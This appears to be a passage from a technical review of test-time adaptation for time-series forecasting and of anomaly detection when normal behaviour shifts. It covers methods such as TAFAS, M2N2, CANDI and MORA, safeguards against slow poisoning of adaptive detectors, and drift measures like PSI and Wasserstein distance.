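Wang and colleagues propose a simple rule against leaks, which is to update only on matured targets, meaning those whose whole horizon has been observed. If a batch of $B$ forecasts starts after reading $t_m$, its last target ends at reading $t_m + B + H - 1$. An update at time $t_k$ may use the batch only if

$$t_m + B + H - 1 \le t_k.$$

The price is delay. For batches of 97, the most common size in their experiments, the wait is as follows:

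| Horizon | Steps until a batch matures | With eight-second readings | With hourly readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 192 | 26 minutes | 8 days |
| 336 | 432 | 58 minutes | 18 days |
| 720 | 816 | 1 hour 49 minutes | 34 days |

After a sudden change, it takes another $L$ steps before a matured batch contains only new data, because the first input windows still include data from before the change. When the window and horizon are both 96 steps, the total wait is 288 steps, or 12 days of hourly readings. Treating each forecast separately, rather than as part of a batch, would shorten the wait for a target to $H$ steps. Wang and colleagues leave such refinements to future work.

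TAFAS was often slightly more accurate with partial targets than with matured targets only, but most differences were below 1%. The largest were on exchange rates with a 336-day horizon, where PatchTST's error was 0.281 with partial targets and 0.305 without. At 720 days, no batch of exchange rates matured before the test data ended, so Wang and colleagues left that setting out. The large gains and losses that Kim and colleagues report at that horizon probably come from partial targets alone.

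### Smaller and different adapters

For seven sensors and a horizon of $H = 720$ steps, the calibration modules in TAFAS have 3.7 million parameters, nearly all of them in the $H \times H$ matrices. Its successors change the size of the modules, the speed of adaptation, or where the correction is applied.

**PETSA**, from *Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, replaces each large matrix with a product of two thin ones, which reduces the parameter count to 110,174. It also adds loss terms that compare the frequencies and distributions of forecasts and targets.

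**DynaTTA**, from *Shift-Aware Test Time Adaptation and Benchmarking for Time-Series Forecasting*, uses recent errors and changes in the model's internal features to estimate how severe the shift is. The estimate controls both the learning rate and the gate, so the modules learn faster after a large shift. A faulty sensor can also look like a large shift, and learning faster would then be a mistake.

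**COSA** (Im and Kwon, 2026) drops the input module and corrects only the forecast, using a gate and a summary of recently observed targets. Wang and colleagues object to the timing of its updates. By their account, COSA trains on the complete targets of one batch before it forecasts the next. With a horizon of 96, the update has then already used 95 of the 96 values in the next batch's first forecast window, the same overlap as in the early online experiments. They left COSA out of their main comparison because training it only on matured targets would have required substantial design changes.

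**Frequency-Aware Calibration** (FAC), by Wang and colleagues, corrects each frequency separately. It takes the Fourier transform $\mathcal{Y}$ of the forecast, multiplies each component by a learned complex number, adds another, and transforms the result back:

$$\hat{Y}' = \hat{Y} + \tanh(\alpha)\;\mathrm{FFT}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{Y} \odot \mathcal{W} + \mathcal{B}\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means componentwise multiplication. A second module treats the input the same way. With seven sensors and a 720-step horizon, FAC has only 11,494 parameters, but it was no faster than TAFAS in most timing tests.

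The table shows squared errors for iTransformer when all adapters use matured targets only:

| Data and horizon | Frozen | TAFAS | PETSA | FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, 96 | 0.448 | 0.442 | 0.439 | 0.440 |
| ETTh1, 720 | 0.701 | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.669 |
| ETTh2, 96 | 0.264 | 0.262 | 0.260 | 0.256 |
| ETTh2, 720 | 0.426 | 0.396 | 0.405 | 0.398 |
| ETTm1, 96 | 0.382 | 0.368 | 0.370 | 0.346 |
| Exchange rates, 336 | 0.316 | 0.301 | 0.311 | 0.298 |

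Every adapter improved on the frozen model here, by only 1 to 10%. In the wider comparison, which covered five forecasters and six datasets, FAC ranked first or second in most cases. It did less well with PatchTST on ETTh1 at 720 steps, where it lowered the error only from 0.711 to 0.710, while TAFAS reached 0.681.

FAC is unlikely to correct forecasts after the pump changes speed. Multiplication can strengthen, weaken or delay a frequency already in the forecast, but it cannot turn a 96-step cycle into a 128-step one. The added term can supply a new cycle, but it adds the same wave to every forecast, regardless of where the pump is in its cycle.

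TAFAS also corrects each variable separately, so its modules cannot learn a new relation between variables. *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) adds corrections across variables. With DLinear, this lowered the error by another 4.5% on average, but raised it from 0.394 to 0.414 on ETTh2 at 720 steps. *DBCM* (2026) finds that forecast errors often follow a few patterns common to all variables, so it combines one shared adapter with small individual ones.

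### Adapting without targets

Some methods avoid the wait by learning from inputs alone. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on electrical transformer temperatures with artificial changes added, and on daily financial data from 2020 to 2025. The milder method only recomputes the means and variances in the network's batch normalisation layers from recent windows. The stronger one trains the scale and offset parameters of these layers. For forecasts, it reduces the differences between the predictions for slightly altered copies of each window. When predicting whether a financial price will rise or fall, it also pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 or 1.

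Training the normalisation parameters on transformer temperatures with gradually drifting mean and variance reduced the errors in the later part of the test, where the drift had accumulated. A sudden switch in the periodic components was much harder to handle. Even after the means and variances were updated, the squared error was about 22 times that of always forecasting the mean. The summary table lists a different method for each kind of change, so it does not show which method handles a given change best.

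On two American stock funds, SPY and QQQ, the stronger method had significantly higher forecasting loss than the frozen model, while refreshing the statistics gave significantly lower loss. The result for the euro–dollar rate is unclear, because the paper describes refreshing as better there but the sign of its test statistic indicates the opposite. In a separate run, the stronger method predicted the correct direction 51.2% of the time on SPY, compared with 50.4% for the frozen model. On QQQ, it was correct 46.3% of the time, compared with 50.3%. With about 1,500 trading days, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the gain on SPY could easily be chance.

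The training objective may explain the harm, because a model's predictions can be perfectly consistent with each other and still be wrong. If a price is equally likely to rise or fall, a predicted probability of 50% has an average log loss of 0.69. Raising the prediction to 80% increases the loss to 0.92, even though the predicted direction is still right half the time. The method skips the training step when uncertainty is high, but this safeguard did not prevent the losses on SPY and QQQ.

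### Sudden and recurring changes

The evidence favours adaptation for changes that are small or slow compared with the delay. After a sudden change, the first matured targets arrive too late to improve the forecasts made just after it. In one example from ETTh2, Lau and colleagues show that DSOF's fast updates tracked an abrupt change, while updates from the buffer produced confident but outdated forecasts. Where the cycles were regular, the fast updates were erratic and the buffer gave steadier results.

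A system that reacts quickly is also more vulnerable to bad readings. Liu and colleagues replaced some observed values with outliers of six standard deviations. The version of STEPS without a limit on its corrections did slightly better on clean data, but got worse faster as the share of outliers grew. A limit is therefore sensible where sensors sometimes fail.

Recurring changes pose a different problem, because an adapter may learn the right correction for a state that has just ended. Suppose a process alternates between two states that last $T$ steps each. The frozen forecaster is unbiased in the first state and off by 1 in the second. An adapter learns this bias perfectly, but its correction always reflects conditions $D$ steps ago, with $D \le T$. The average squared bias is then

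$$\text{frozen: } \frac{1}{2}, \qquad\qquad \text{adapted: } \frac{D}{T}.$$

Adaptation helps only if each state lasts more than twice as long as the delay. With the pumping station's delay of 26 minutes, a change in inflow must last more than 51 minutes. For hourly data with a delay of 96 steps, adapting to weekends increases the number of biased hours from 48 to 96 of the 168 in a week. The adapted model does not correct the weekend forecasts in time, and then applies the weekend's correction to the following Wednesday and Thursday. An attempt to improve weekend traffic forecasts by adaptation failed.

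A correction that depends on the input can do better if the input shows which state the series is in. For weekends, a calendar variable in the original model is simpler. For irregular states, PROCEED can respond as soon as the input resembles a drift it was trained on, and FSNet's memory serves a similar purpose.

Keeping the frozen forecaster running beside the adapted one also limits the damage. *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) combines a frozen pretrained forecaster with a linear model continually fitted to new data. It weights the two by their past performance, using one component that reacts quickly and another that reacts slowly. An operator can do the same with any adapter, and can base the weights on the first few steps of each forecast, since their true values arrive long before those for the full forecast are complete.

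## Detecting anomalies when normal behaviour changes

Updating an anomaly detector is harder than updating a forecaster, because its alarms are rarely labelled and a harmless change in how a plant is run can look just like a fault.

Suppose the pumping station replaces a worn pump with a stronger one, which raises the pressure in the outlet pipe. A blockage further down the pipe would do the same. In both cases, the detector receives windows unlike those in its training data and reconstructs them badly. *When Model Meets New Normals* (Kim, Park and Choo, 2023) defines an anomaly as a reading with a very low probability under the distribution of normal behaviour. The detector learns that distribution only from training data, so after a change it also assigns a low probability to the new normal readings.

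It can be hard to tell a change in normal behaviour from an anomaly, a problem that *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Park, Chiang and Milani, 2025) calls the drift–anomaly ambiguity. The problem is worst during a transition, when windows mix old and new behaviour, and with recurring faults, whose regularity resembles the start of a new normal state. In one of the paper's examples, a heart monitor's signal changes when a person starts to run, and an irregular heartbeat during the run stands out only when compared with other readings taken while running.

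A detector that is never updated will keep raising false alarms after normal behaviour changes, but one that learns from every new reading will eventually treat a lasting fault as normal.

### How a small shift multiplies false alarms

Suppose the anomaly scores of normal readings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If a harmless change raises the mean score by $m$, the false-alarm rate becomes

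$$1 - \Phi(2.33 - m),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With one reading a minute, or 1,440 a day, this gives:

| Rise in the mean score | False-alarm rate | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 49 |
| 1 | 9.2% | 133 |
| 2 | 37% | 536 |
| 3 | 75% | 1,080 |

A shift of one standard deviation is easy to overlook on a chart, but it multiplies the false alarms by nine. Suppose a real fault also occurs, lasting 30 minutes with a mean score of 3, and triggers about 22 alarms. The share of that day's alarms that are genuine falls from about 61% before the shift to only 15% after it.

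A stricter threshold reduces the number of alarms but makes the relative increase larger. If the threshold flags 0.1% of normal readings, the same shift increases alarms eighteenfold, from 1.4 to 26 a day.

The simplest fix is to change only the threshold. Raising it by 1 brings false alarms back to 14 a day. If faults add 3 to the current normal score, the detector still flags 75% of faulty readings. But if the mean score of faulty readings stays at 3 while normal scores rise, it flags only 37%. Once normal readings score as high as faulty ones, no threshold can separate them.

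In *Segmented Confidence Sequences and Multi-Scale Adaptive Confidence Segments for Anomaly Detection*, Li and Gautam (2025) tested thresholds that adjust to recent scores. On sensor data from chip manufacturing, a fixed threshold at the 99th percentile of the training errors caught 6 of 143 anomalies, with 12 false alarms. Two of their adaptive thresholds each caught 30, with 81 and 104 false alarms. The comparison doesn't show that adapting helped, because a lower fixed threshold, which they did not test, would also have caught more anomalies and raised more false alarms.

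### M2N2: following the trend and learning from low scores

If moving the threshold is not enough, the detector itself has to change. M2N2, the method that Kim, Park and Choo propose, removes slow changes in level and also updates the detector on readings that it judges normal. It processes the stream in windows of $w$ readings that do not overlap:

1. Compute the mean $\hat\mu$ of the latest window and update the trend estimate, $\mu_t = \gamma\,\mu_{t-w} + (1-\gamma)\,\hat\mu$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.
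2. Subtract $\mu_t$ from the readings, let the detector reconstruct the result, and add $\mu_t$ back.
3. Set $\hat y_i = 1$ for every reading $i$ whose score exceeds the threshold, and $\hat y_i = 0$ for the others.
4. Update the detector's parameters $\theta$ using only the readings judged normal:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \sum_i (1-\hat y_i)\,(\hat x_i - x_i)^2.$$

Here $\hat x_i$ is the reconstruction of reading $x_i$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The trend estimate uses all readings, including those judged anomalous. Otherwise, after a large jump, every new reading would exceed the threshold and be excluded, and the estimate would never adjust.

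The value of $\gamma$ determines how long a steady fault stays visible. After a lasting jump, a share $\gamma^n$ of the gap remains after $n$ windows. With ten-minute windows, half the gap is gone after about 70 minutes if $\gamma = 0.9$, and after 11.5 hours if $\gamma = 0.99$. The method subtracts the higher pressure caused by a blocked pipe as quickly as it subtracts the higher pressure caused by a new pump.

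A standard test of such methods is SWaT, a dataset from a small water treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators. It has seven days of normal operation for training, followed by four days with simulated attacks. Kim, Park and Choo added M2N2 to a simple autoencoder, a network that compresses each window and reconstructs it. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous reading scores higher than a random normal one (0.5 is chance), and AUPRC, which summarises precision over all levels of recall:

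| Data | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, M2N2 | AUPRC, frozen | AUPRC, M2N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.832 | 0.892 | 0.722 | 0.780 |
| Water distribution (WADI) | 0.485 | 0.624 | 0.052 | 0.081 |
| Mars rover, one series (P-15) | 0.645 | 0.801 | 0.061 | 0.575 |
| Yahoo, one series (A1-R20) | 0.367 | 0.971 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Card payments | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.055 | 0.063 |

The card payments hardly shift between training and test, so there was little to gain from adaptation. Kim, Park and Choo selected the rover and Yahoo series for their shifts, so those results show how well M2N2 can do under a strong shift rather than how well it usually does. Detectors without adaptation sometimes did better than M2N2. On WADI, for example, the reconstruction-based detector USAD reached an AUPRC of 0.205.

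The benefit of M2N2's two parts, trend removal and model updates, varies by dataset. On SWaT, updates alone raised the AUROC to 0.888, almost the full gain. On the rover series, updates alone left the AUPRC at 0.060 and trend removal alone raised it to 0.124, but together they raised it to 0.575. This is probably because, after the jump, few new readings scored low enough for the updates to use until the trend estimate had caught up.

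M2N2 also has limits under long drift. On AnoShift, a benchmark with training data from 2006 to 2010, it raised the AUROC for 2014 and 2015 from 0.208 to 0.424, which is still below the 0.5 expected from random scores.

### CANDI: learning from likely false alarms

M2N2 learns from readings that the detector already reconstructs well, and these have little to teach it. The normal readings that trigger false alarms would teach it more. Kim, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *CANDI*, try to find them among the alarms:

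1. Before deployment, score a set of normal windows that the detector was not trained on. Set the threshold so that a small share of them, such as 5%, exceeds it.
2. Store the internal codes that the detector's encoder gives to these known false alarms.
3. In use, compute the code $z_t$ of every window that raises an alarm, and its distance to the nearest stored code $z_r$:

$$D^2 = \min_r\,(z_t - z_r)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z_t - z_r),$$

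where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the codes of all the normal windows from step 1.

4. If $D^2$ is below a fixed limit, treat the window as a likely false alarm and use it for training.
5. Add windows with scores below the threshold if their codes are close to those of normal windows with middling scores.

The limit in step 4 is the 5th percentile of a chi-squared distribution. It is a rule of thumb, because that distribution describes the distance of a normally distributed code from the mean, while step 4 uses the distance to the nearest of many stored codes.

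CANDI leaves the detector frozen and trains only an added module at its input and output. Like TAFAS, the forecasting adapter described earlier, the module adds a gated correction to each sensor's signal. But it computes the corrections with a small filter over time and an attention layer across sensors, so they can respond to changed relations between sensors. Freezing the encoder keeps the stored codes comparable with new ones. When Kim, Mok and colleagues used their selection rule but updated the whole detector, the F1 score on SWaT was 0.22, below the frozen detector's 0.29.

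They compared CANDI with their own implementation of M2N2 on SWaT and on five machines from the Server Machine Dataset (SMD), again chosen for their shifts. These are the AUROC values with the 5% threshold:

| Data | Frozen | M2N2 | CANDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.827 | 0.891 | 0.888 |
| SMD, machine 1-7 | 0.883 | 0.886 | 0.922 |
| SMD, machine 1-8 | 0.719 | 0.772 | 0.867 |
| SMD, machine 2-1 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.780 |
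| SMD, machine 2-4 | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.899 |
| SMD, machine 3-2 | 0.451 | 0.640 | 0.717 |

CANDI did better on every server, but the simpler M2N2 did as well on SWaT. M2N2 also depends more on the threshold. On machine 2-4, a 1% threshold raised M2N2's AUROC to 0.895, close to CANDI's 0.908. With TimesNet as the detector on the same machine, M2N2 raised the AUROC from 0.762 to 0.818 and CANDI left it unchanged. Kim, Mok and colleagues suggest that this machine's data may have shifted little, but that does not fit M2N2's gain. On a broader collection of 200 multivariate series, CANDI led in AUROC by only 0.75 to 0.74.

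The abstract's claim that CANDI needs fewer samples than M2N2 also does not hold in every case. On machine 1-8, the full method used 81% of the windows, compared with 50% for M2N2. On machine 2-1, it used 48%. A version trained only on likely false alarms used less than 2% of the data there, but its AUROC was 0.735, compared with 0.780 for the full method.

The selection rule also let many real anomalies through. Of the windows that the full method selected as false alarms, 11% on machine 1-8 and 25% on machine 2-1 were real anomalies. Including the windows from step 5, CANDI trained on 675 of machine 1-8's 943 anomalous windows as if they were normal. Detection still improved, so some contamination is tolerable, at least when normal windows greatly outnumber anomalous ones.

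### MORA: judging a short segment by its longer context

A model can also avoid learning from faults by not updating at all. *MORA* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence from the recent past instead. A sudden rise in pressure may look strange in a window of 16 readings but ordinary in one of 320 that shows how it developed.

MORA takes a short and a long window that end at the same moment. One encoder turns each into a code of the same size, and two decoders then reconstruct the short segment, one from each code. Let $S^{\text{short}}$ and $S^{\text{long}}$ be their mean squared errors. The final score is

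$$S = S^{\text{short}} - \gamma\,\max\big(S^{\text{short}} - S^{\text{long}},\,0\big),$$

where $\gamma$ now stands for a correction strength between 0 and 1 that a small network chooses for each window. If the errors are 9 from the short view and 3 from the long one, and $\gamma = 0.5$, the score falls from 9 to 6. If the long view gives an error of 12, the score stays at 9. The long view can therefore lower a score but never raise it. Scoring only the short segment also avoids the dilution that long windows cause.

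Because MORA does not learn after deployment, the long view can account only for changes that resemble those in its training data, such as a gradual return to normal after a heavy load. It may not help with a new type of pump. The method could also miss faults that develop in a familiar way, because it would lower their anomaly scores too.

Training gives the network that chooses $\gamma$ little guidance on when to keep it small. It minimises the final score on reference data, and a larger $\gamma$ can only lower that score. Apart from an optional penalty, nothing in the objective discourages a $\gamma$ close to 1, which would select the smaller of the two errors.

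Mou and colleagues tested MORA on four datasets, using an F1 score computed at the best threshold for each method. The table also shows two simpler versions, where they reported separate results:

| Data | MORA | Short view only | Weighted average of both scores | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers (SMD) | 70.0 | 67.2 | 68.5 | 60.7 |
| Computing cluster (Exathlon) | 74.8 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 70.2 |
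| Satellite (ESA) | 84.6 | – | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Application servers (ASD) | 42.5 | – | 37.4 | 50.5 |

MORA had the best average rank among 24 methods. However, the short view alone did as well on Exathlon, where the training and test data differed most, and a plain weighted average did as well on the satellite data. On a measure that does not depend on a threshold, MORA scored higher than the weighted average on Exathlon, by 94.3 to 89.5. The scores that do depend on a threshold use the best one, which requires labels to choose, so they are higher than an operator could expect. Mou and colleagues did not test SWaT or compare MORA with M2N2 or CANDI, so its advantage over adaptive detectors is unknown.

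### Updating only on normal readings

M2N2 and CANDI both assume that a detector will improve if it learns from the right readings. *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (Mao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by using the benchmark labels to exclude every anomalous reading from the updates. No operator could do this in practice, but the test shows whether better selection of readings would solve the problem.

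They used an autoencoder with windows of 12 readings and compared three versions that started from the same trained model:

- The frozen version never updated.
- The practical version updated on readings with scores below the 95th percentile of the scores on held-out training data.
- The normal-only version updated on all readings labelled normal.

Each version scored a window before learning from it. Nine benchmark families, four optimiser settings and five random seeds gave 180 combinations. Mao and colleagues counted an increase in AUPRC of more than half a percentage point over the frozen version as a clear gain. For benchmarks with several machines or channels, they used the median change.

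The normal-only version achieved a clear gain in 90 of the 180 settings, but its AUPRC fell in 75. The practical version achieved a clear gain in only 27 settings, all among those 90. Perfect selection therefore added clear gains in 63 settings, but neither version achieved one in the other 90.

The table shows the change in AUPRC from normal-only updates, in percentage points, over the 20 settings for each benchmark:

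| Benchmark | Source of the data | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECCO | Water treatment | +44.7 | +12.3 | +58.4 |
| PUMP | Water treatment | +32.8 | +25.0 | +41.3 |
| PSM | Servers | +12.4 | −2.3 | +24.7 |
| SWaT | Water treatment | +12.2 | +7.2 | +15.0 |
| SMD | Servers | +2.1 | 0.0 | +6.1 |
| MSL | Mars rover | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| SMAP | Satellite | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Genesis | Machinery | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
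| Daphnet | Motion sensors worn by patients | −8.8 | −21.7 | 0.0 |

All 90 clear gains come from the first five benchmarks. The outcome depends mostly on the data and much less on the optimiser or the seed, so the experiment amounts to nine independent observations rather than 180. Resampling the benchmarks gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81% for the share of settings in which neither version helps. The median can also hide large effects on individual series. For example, MSL shows no gain here, although it contains the rover series on which M2N2 did well.

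Other detectors benefited less. With updates to the whole model, the normal-only version clearly improved USAD in 81 of 180 settings and a recurrent autoencoder in 40.

Mao and colleagues also tested versions modelled on M2N2 and CANDI, in 45 settings each. With M2N2's trend removal, the practical rule produced clear gains in 9 settings, and normal-only updates did so in 30. With CANDI's selection rule and added module, the practical version produced clear gains in 7 settings. Removing all real anomalies from the selected windows raised this only to 8, but training on every fully normal window raised it to 25. Excluding normal windows therefore seems to hurt CANDI's rule more than including anomalies does.

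Some of the 63 rescued settings in the main result may have improved because the normal-only version learned from more data rather than cleaner data. For example, if the practical rule accepts six readings in a window and the labels mark all 12 as normal, the normal-only version learns from twice as many readings.

### Why lower reconstruction error can mean worse detection

Mao and colleagues measured reconstruction error on the same normal readings just before and just after each normal-only update, and it fell in all 180 settings. This is almost guaranteed, because gradient descent has just trained on those readings. It doesn't show that the detector will reconstruct the next window any better.

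Even a lasting reduction in the reconstruction error on normal readings is not enough, because detection depends on anomalies scoring higher than normal readings, and the training loss includes no anomalies. The detector uses the same parameters to reconstruct normal readings and faults, so an update that lowers the error on normal readings can also lower it on faults. In the extreme case, a network that learns to copy any input has no reconstruction error and detects nothing.

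A small example shows how the order can reverse. Take two sensors, measured as deviations from their usual values, and a detector that can reproduce only points on one straight line through the origin. For a reading at distance $r$ from the origin and at an angle $\varphi$ to that line, the squared error is $r^2 \sin^2\varphi$. In the old state, normal readings lie along a line at 45°. The process then enters a new state at 30°, and the detector turns its line to match:

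| Reading | Direction | Distance | Error before the update | Error after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, old state | 45° | 3 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Normal, new state | 30° | 3 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Fault | 15° | 2 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

Before the update, the fault has the highest score. The update, which uses only normal readings, removes all the error on the new normal readings but also cuts the fault's score by almost three quarters. If the process then returns to its old state, harmless readings score more than twice as high as the fault.

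To look for this effect in real data, Mao and colleagues paired the normal readings that scored highest under the frozen detector with the anomalies that scored lowest. They counted in how many more pairs the anomaly scored higher after adaptation than before. On PUMP, the scores of these normal readings fell sharply, while those of the anomalies hardly changed. On Daphnet, the anomalies' scores fell too, and detection got worse.

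Across all settings, the improvement in these pairs had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the gain in AUPRC. Some correlation is expected, since both measure how well the detector ranks anomalies. Within single benchmarks, the correlation was only 0.11, so the pairs don't explain why one optimiser or seed did better than another on the same data.

An operator can make a similar check with recordings of past faults. If an update lowers the scores of those faults as much as it lowers the scores that caused false alarms, it has not made faults easier to distinguish from normal behaviour. Without recorded faults, the operator cannot tell from the reconstruction error whether the adapted detector is better.

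### Deliberate changes and safeguards

Learning from the stream also creates a security risk. An attacker who can influence the readings may be able to change them so slowly that the detector classifies each step as normal and learns from it. Eventually the detector accepts a state that it would have flagged if the change had been sudden. Slow wear can have the same effect.

Updating a detector only on readings judged normal offers limited protection, because the detector makes that judgement using what it has already learned. *When Normality Shifts* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), which studies tables of records rather than time series, warns that indiscriminate updates make a model learn anomalies as normal. Its method learns only from the records it is most confident about, and trains the model to reconstruct likely anomalies poorly. This helps against accidental contamination, but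 may not stop an attacker who changes readings slowly so that they look normal. Good results on SWaT are weak evidence of protection against such an attacker, because the attacks in that dataset targeted the water plant rather than a detector that learns.

Several safeguards limit the damage:

- **Limited updates.** Training only a small module, as CANDI does, preserves the original detector and makes it easy to undo a bad update. A cap on each step is not enough, since many small steps can add up, so the operator should also limit the total distance from the original model.
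- **A frozen reference model.** A copy of the original detector compares new readings with the original normal state, however slowly they got there. It will keep raising alarms after a harmless change, so its disagreements with the adapted detector are better treated as one case for review than as hundreds of separate alarms.
- **Human review.** Kim, Park and Choo suggest asking people to label a selection of the new readings. At the pumping station, a technician can check the maintenance log, see that the higher pressure began with the new pump, and approve the new state.
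- **Waiting for repetition.** AnDri, the method by Park and colleagues, accepts an unfamiliar pattern as normal only after enough similar recent segments have formed a cluster. This keeps out isolated faults but not persistent ones.
- **Fixed physical limits.** An alarm for a dangerously high water level should not depend on a learned model at all.

The frozen reference model works best alongside human review. It can show that the station has moved away from its original state, but only someone who knows the station can judge whether that change was expected.

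## Measuring a shift and predicting its harm

A severity measure quantifies how far apart two sets of readings are, such as last month's and this week's. It requires no labels or forecast errors, so an operator can compute it as soon as the readings arrive. Many monitoring systems raise an alarm when it is high, which makes sense only if larger shifts reduce the model's accuracy more.

### Four common measures

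Let $F$ and $G$ be the cumulative distribution functions of one sensor's earlier and recent readings. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average distance that readings have to move to turn one distribution into the other, in the sensor's own units. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two functions:

$$W_1 = \int_0^1 \left|F^{-1}(u)-G^{-1}(u)\right|du, \qquad D_{\text{KS}} = \sup_x \left|F(x)-G(x)\right|.$$

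The Population Stability Index (PSI) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence sort the readings into bins. If bin $b$ holds a share $p_b$ of the earlier readings and $q_b$ of the recent ones, then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_b (q_b-p_b)\ln\frac{q_b}{p_b}, \qquad D_{\text{JS}} = \frac12\sum_b\left(p_b\ln\frac{2p_b}{p_b+q_b}+q_b\ln\frac{2q_b}{p_b+q_b}\right).$$

PSI has no upper limit, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence lies between 0 and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

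Suppose a pressure sensor used to read 1, 2, 3 and 4 bar equally often, and each whole number of bars has its own bin:

| Change | Wasserstein-1 | KS | PSI | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of all readings move from 1 to 2 bar | 0.1 bar | 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.011 |
| A tenth of all readings move from 1 to 4 bar | 0.3 bar | 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.011 |
| Every reading rises by 1 bar | 1.0 bar | 0.25 | undefined | 0.17 |
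| The same readings arrive in a different order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the Wasserstein distance changes when the same share of readings moves further. PSI is undefined in the third row because some bins are empty in one of the two samples. *Harbormaster* (2026), a system for detecting anomalies at sea, replaces empty shares with $10^{-6}$, which would give a PSI of 6.2 here. Using $10^{-4}$ instead would give 3.9, so the result depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence when some bins are rarely filled, because it remains defined when bins are empty.

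### Setting an alarm threshold

PSI comes with a popular rule of thumb from credit scoring. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), values below 0.1 mean no substantial change and values of 0.25 or more mean a substantial one. Ba objects that these limits have no statistical basis, because chance differences produce a higher PSI in small samples than in large ones. For $n$ earlier and $m$ recent readings in $r$ bins, all independent and from the same distribution,

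$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\text{PSI}$$

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $r-1$ degrees of freedom. With ten bins and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold should be 0.17 for two samples of 200 readings and 0.0017 for two samples of 20,000. The larger samples can therefore trigger an alarm over a change far too small to matter.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records whose distribution never changed. With ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days when each daily batch had 50 records, on 29 days with 100 records, and on fewer than two days with 200. In batches of 50, chance alone gives an average PSI of about $9/50 = 0.18$ per variable, which is already close to the threshold. The KS test raised false alarms on an average of at most 0.4 days out of 30.

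Correlation between neighbouring sensor readings causes false alarms here as well. *Instability and Information* (2015) finds that larger samples make this worse for the KS test. *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (2025) allows for correlation by resampling whole blocks of consecutive readings, but samples of 100 or 200 readings were enough only when the correlation was weak. More simply, an operator can compute the measure between many pairs of past weeks in which nothing changed and set the threshold above nearly all of those values.

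Testing more sensors also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an operator tests each of 52 independent variables at a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%. Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than $\alpha k/K$, where $k$ is its position. It then flags the variable with that p-value and all those before it. For independent tests, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged variables at or below $\alpha$.

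### What the measures ignore

None of the four measures depends on the order of the readings, as the last row of the table shows. If the pumping cycle lengthens from 96 to 128 steps but the water still moves between the same two levels, all four stay near zero, even though a forecaster that copies the reading from 96 steps earlier no longer works. The measures also treat each sensor separately, so they don't detect when the correlation between pressure and flow changes from 0.9 to −0.9.

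These measures also don't account for how a model uses its inputs. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) therefore weights each variable's KS statistic or Wasserstein distance by the variable's importance to the classifier, so a large shift in a variable that the classifier hardly uses adds little to the total. The weights don't help detect changes in cycles or correlations, which leave every term in the total at zero.

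### Severe shifts that did no harm

Bishi and colleagues tested whether the severity of a shift predicts forecast error. They applied two pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, to three road traffic datasets with 1,248 sensors in total, without further training. METR-LA and PEMS-BAY contain speeds recorded every five minutes, and LargeST-SD contains vehicle counts for each 15-minute interval. Both models forecast the next 12 readings from the last 512.

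For each dataset, they compared weekdays with weekends, peak with off-peak hours, and most of the sensors with a group from another location. This gave nine shifts. The table shows the Wasserstein distance and the change in mean absolute error. The distances are comparable only within a dataset:

| Dataset | Shift | Wasserstein-1 | Chronos-2 error | TimesFM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Weekends | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
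| METR-LA | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| METR-LA | Other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY | Weekends | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| PEMS-BAY | Other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| LargeST-SD | Weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| LargeST-SD | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| LargeST-SD | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

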